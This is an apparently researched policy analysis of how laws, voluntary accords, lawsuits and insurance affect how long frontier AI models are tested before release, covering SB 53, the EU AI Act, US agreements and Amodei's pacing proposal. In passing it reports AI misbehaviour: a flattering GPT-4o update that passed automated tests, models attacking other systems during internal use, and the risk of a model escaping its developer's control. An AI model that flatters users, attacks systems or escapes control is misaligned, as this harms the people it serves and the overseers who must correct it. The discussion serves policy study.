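Under SB 53, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety policy and follow it. It must also publish a report by the time it releases each new frontier model, summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. The law doesn't specify which tests to run or how long they should take. Nolan quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, as saying the duty is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

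In the simple testing-time model, where a week's delay costs $100 million, SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is less than the cost of two hours' delay. Public proof that a company had lied would probably hurt it more than the fine. SB 53 is therefore most useful against a company that promises a month of testing and secretly does a week. It does little about a company that promises only a week, and it gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep promises vague.

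The testing times that outsiders have published show no clear rise since the law took effect. The UK AI Security Institute had less time with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, than with its predecessor. Two models are too few to show that the law failed, but no known study has found that it made anyone's tests longer.

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a bad test result could have made a launch illegal. The governor and legislature later agreed on a version that dropped the ban and closely follows California's SB 53, though it requires companies to report a safety incident within 72 hours rather than 15 days.

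Anthropic supported state laws of this kind, but its June 2026 proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argue that AI is advancing so fast that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient".

### What the European Union requires

The EU AI Act goes further than the state laws by requiring tests. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce the serious risks they find. These duties took effect in August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the European Commission had to wait another year before it could enforce them by demanding information, gaining access to models or ordering recalls.

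A company can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, whose safety chapter the European Commission (2025) published in July. Meta declined to sign the code but must still comply with the Act. The Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so it treats rivals more equally than a voluntary promise does.

Neither the EU's AI Act nor its code of practice requires companies to wait between notifying regulators and releasing a model. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's threshold for computing power. Under the code, a company must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks before putting the model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP, but it could do both on the same day. A company acting in good faith may send an interim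 version first and the full report up to 15 working days later.

The code's 20 working days are the closest any of these rules comes to a minimum testing time. In the simple model, the firm would choose to test for 3.2 weeks. Requiring four weeks would cost the firm only about $13 million. If a missed flaw would cost outsiders $15 billion, the extra time would save them about $194 million on average.

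But if a rival had tripled the cost of delay, the same four weeks would cost the firm about $430 million more than the one week it would otherwise choose. A rule that also held back the rival would remove much of that cost. This is the strongest economic argument for a common rule, but it holds only if the rule covers the competitors a company fears.

The published dates don't show whether companies follow the 20-day guideline. After enforcement began, Apollo Research and SecureBio both had less time than that with OpenAI's models, but the guideline also covers companies' own testers, who may have had longer.

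The code requires independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions described in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. A company doesn't need them if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Similar benchmark scores are part of the evidence for the first exception, which could be a serious weakness because the flattering GPT-4o update of 2025 also did well on OpenAI's automated tests. The second exception matters most for unfamiliar dangers, which few people know how to test for.

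CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code may shape expectations for frontier AI worldwide. Developers usually sell the same model everywhere, so a test done for Europe can protect Americans too.

### American agreements without penalties

The US government mostly tests AI models when their developers agree to it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that in May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI can test these companies' models before and after release, but the announcement gave it no power to stop a launch. AI CERTs reports that CAISI says it has completed more than 40 evaluations. Companies do, then, give the government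 access, but the count doesn't show how long the tests took or whether any of them changed a release.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, Newsday (2026) reported. Companies can refuse to take part. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licensing or preclearance.

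The order was weaker than an earlier draft. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) writes that Trump rejected that draft in May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Fear of slowing the industry can therefore weaken government rules as well as company tests.

Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

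1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes what they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The Accord covers training as well as release, which the state laws mostly don't. But it sets no deadlines or penalties, and an audit of whether controls work doesn't test whether a particular AI model is dangerous. In Gan's model, the Accord doesn't slow the race at all.

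Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei considered it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text allows for future laws, so the Accord could lead to binding rules or become an excuse to postpone them. Two months of releases is too short a record to tell whether the Accord has changed anyone's testing.

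### Amodei's waiting period

*Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises five principles for a federal law that Amodei proposed on 30 November 2026. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess a model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. The government or licensed testers would test models and could block both releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do at banks. The fourth principle is a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and the fifth would block models whose abilities had advanced faster than safety and security.

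Under the speed limit, a company could not use a much stronger model to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. A minimum testing time would instead delay the model's release. Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March. With a 60-day wait, the company could not use the model to build its successor until 30 April, but the wait itself would not stop the company from selling it on 2 March. With a minimum of 20 working days of testing, the company could not sell the model until 29 March, but its researchers could use it to build the successor from the first day.

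A required wait gives people time to study a model before it speeds up the next round of research, while a required testing period protects the public from the model itself. Neither rule guarantees thorough testing, because a company could leave its testers idle the whole time.

The 60-day wait might slow progress less than it seems. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). At that rate, 60 days without any AI help would delay progress by about 30 days. A company could keep using its older models during the wait, so the delay would be shorter unless the new model sped up research much more than its predecessors had.

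Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The blogger Häggström calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that a 14-day wait for each of six generations of models would gain the world only 84 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would gain 360 to 540. Häggström thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do.

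The Straits Times takes the difference between 14 days and 60 as a sign of investor pressure to keep releasing models. This is possible, but the article names no investor who objected to a longer wait. Fear of rivals would explain the choice equally well, since Anthropic would lose less of its lead if every company had to wait.

### When a government could block a release

Mandatory tests protect people only if a bad result has consequences. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack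 or the model escaping its developer's control.

The word "imminent" would make that power hard to use. A test can show that a model can help make a biological weapon, but it can rarely show that somebody is about to make one. This draft would require the government to prove that a model is about to cause a disaster, whereas drug regulation requires the company to prove that its drug is safe.

Under the draft, companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. But a company could still replace a strict evaluator with a more lenient one the next time. Anthropic's June proposals addressed this with a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, according to The Decoder.

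The draft would also override some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill, and argued that it could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft translated the June proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unconvinced because lawmakers tend to treat the first draft they see as the starting point for a compromise.

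Amodei's November principles are stronger than that draft, but they are not yet a bill. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that they were received coolly outside Anthropic. According to *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. That could improve the chances of a stricter law.

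### Whether rules protect the leading companies

Critics of such laws say they help the companies that are already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slowdown. A rule that slowed every company could preserve Anthropic's lead. Fixed costs also take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If lawyers and outside evaluators cost $20 million a year, a startup with $100 million in revenue would spend a fifth of it on them, while Anthropic would spend about 0.03% at its current rate of sales.

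Supporters reply that the rules can exempt small companies. SB 53's main duties start at $500 million in revenue, and Amodei's principles apply only at or near the frontier. A waiting period might help a challenger, because the leader would have to delay releasing its stronger model while the challenger caught up using weaker ones.

Exempting companies with low revenue from testing requirements works for ordinary startups, but it would also exempt some of the most dangerous models, because a company can spend enough to build a frontier model before it has much revenue. A threshold based on a model's abilities would work better, and public funding could cover testing costs for a small company whose model crossed it.

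Karpf's criticism is a good reason for Congress not to let Anthropic write the rules. But a company can gain from a law that also protects the public, so his criticism doesn't show that a rule is bad.

### Two states sue OpenAI

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging that they put speed to market ahead of safety. The state's two main claims are that OpenAI broke Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices by advertising ChatGPT as safe and reliable, and that ChatGPT is a public nuisance, which a court could order OpenAI to fix. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026).

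The deception claim might lead OpenAI to improve its advertising more than its tests, because a company can reduce the risk of such a claim either by testing more thoroughly or by promising less, and promising less is cheaper. The nuisance claim concerns the harm itself, so better testing would be a more useful defence against it.

Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he himself chose which ChatGPT features went into production. A personal judgment could matter more than a large fine on the company because it would fall on someone who can delay a launch. Limited liability protects shareholders, and executives bear only a small share of the company's losses.

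California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports that the state claims the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the case reaches a judgment, the court may have to decide what precautions a careful developer would have taken during an internal test. That could give every developer a standard to meet, as the negligence rule does in the simple model.

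Neither case has a known ruling on the merits or a known effect on testing time. Lawsuits can also discourage companies from keeping careful records. Ford's crash tests helped justify punitive damages in the Pinto case, so an AI company's lawyers may prefer that testers not write down every doubt. A law could reduce this problem by giving companies some credit for flaws they found, reported and fixed before launch.

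### Insurance rewards testing only if the price depends on it

Insurance could give firms a financial reason to invest in safety long before a court rules, but badly designed cover discourages it. Suppose that in the simple model an insurer agrees, for a fixed premium, to pay everything above the first $1 billion of a $5 billion loss. The firm then has only $1 billion at stake, and its best choice is not to test at all.

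If the insurer instead sets the premium at its expected cost after seeing the tests, the firm would pay $800 million without testing and $160 million after 3.2 weeks of testing. It would then test for 3.2 weeks, the same as with no insurance. It would test for longer only if it were liable for more of the harm to outsiders and bought cover for that too.

Insurers find AI risks hard to assess because they have little experience of large AI accidents, and some would prefer to avoid the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard insurance wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A company without cover bears more of the losses it causes, which should encourage testing if it can pay for them,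 but victims bear any losses it can't pay.

Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. The startup AIUC insures AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) after auditing them against its own standard. These policies mainly suit businesses that use AI and worry about everyday errors. Insurers can learn from many small claims, but they can't use them to work out what to charge for covering a rare catastrophe.

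Frontier developers have little insurance compared with what they could owe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, which is 6% of the loss assumed in the simple model. No public evidence shows that any frontier developer pays a lower premium because it tests for longer. A law requiring large developers to carry much more insurance would give insurers a reason to inspect the tests, although Anthropic has told investors that the whole industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

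### Better tests in the same number of days

Some measures make testing more thorough without delaying a release. The EU code expects companies to give evaluators enough computing power and, where appropriate, a version of the model with few safeguards. It also protects independent researchers from legal retaliation if they test a model in good faith after launch. The company doesn't choose these researchers and can't punish them by ending a contract.

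Evaluators embedded in AI companies could add even more testing time, because they can design tests while a model is still in training and spend fewer of the final days before release on preparation. A law guaranteeing their access would make it more secure, since a company can withdraw a voluntary invitation after an embarrassing finding.

Governments can also contribute knowledge of weapons and attacks that a company's own testers may never have heard of. Under the June order, the National Security Agency runs classified tests (Ropes & Gray, 2026). But if the results stay secret, outsiders can't check whether the company fixed any problems the tests found.

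Subsidizing tests could cost far less than delaying releases. At the prices Chris Canal gave Axios, 20 unpublished software flaws for a hard hacking test would cost $1 million to $2 million. In the simple model, a week's delay costs at least 50 times as much. Each company has some reason to let others pay for the test, since a good one can also help its rivals. A public fund could pay for the test once and let independent evaluators use it on every company's models, keeping the questions secret so that developers couldn't train on them.

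### How companies might adapt

Companies can comply with a testing rule without testing well. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that OpenAI's proposals for a federal framework list duties that have to be introduced in sequence and depend on unstated prerequisites. An audit, for example, needs a reliable way to measure risk and people qualified to use it. If a law requires audits before these exist, companies may buy whatever certificate is available. Under Anthropic's early rule of testing every three months, teams similarly put the schedule ahead of the quality of the tests.

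A rule that applies only at public release may also shift the risk to companies' internal use of models. During a compulsory four-week test, staff could use the new model for coding and research, and it might attack other systems, as OpenAI's models did in July. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send California regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Amodei's proposal would go further by letting testers block internal training as well as a launch. Such a rule would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can see a public release but need access to a company's computers to see how its staff use a model.

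Companies could also launch first in countries with weaker rules. Medical device makers did this for years when Europe demanded less clinical evidence than the United States. A company that postpones only its European launch may do no extra testing before Americans get the model, though Europeans would benefit from the discovery of any flaws in the meantime. Europeans lose that benefit if the company publishes the model's weights abroad, because they can download the model the same day.
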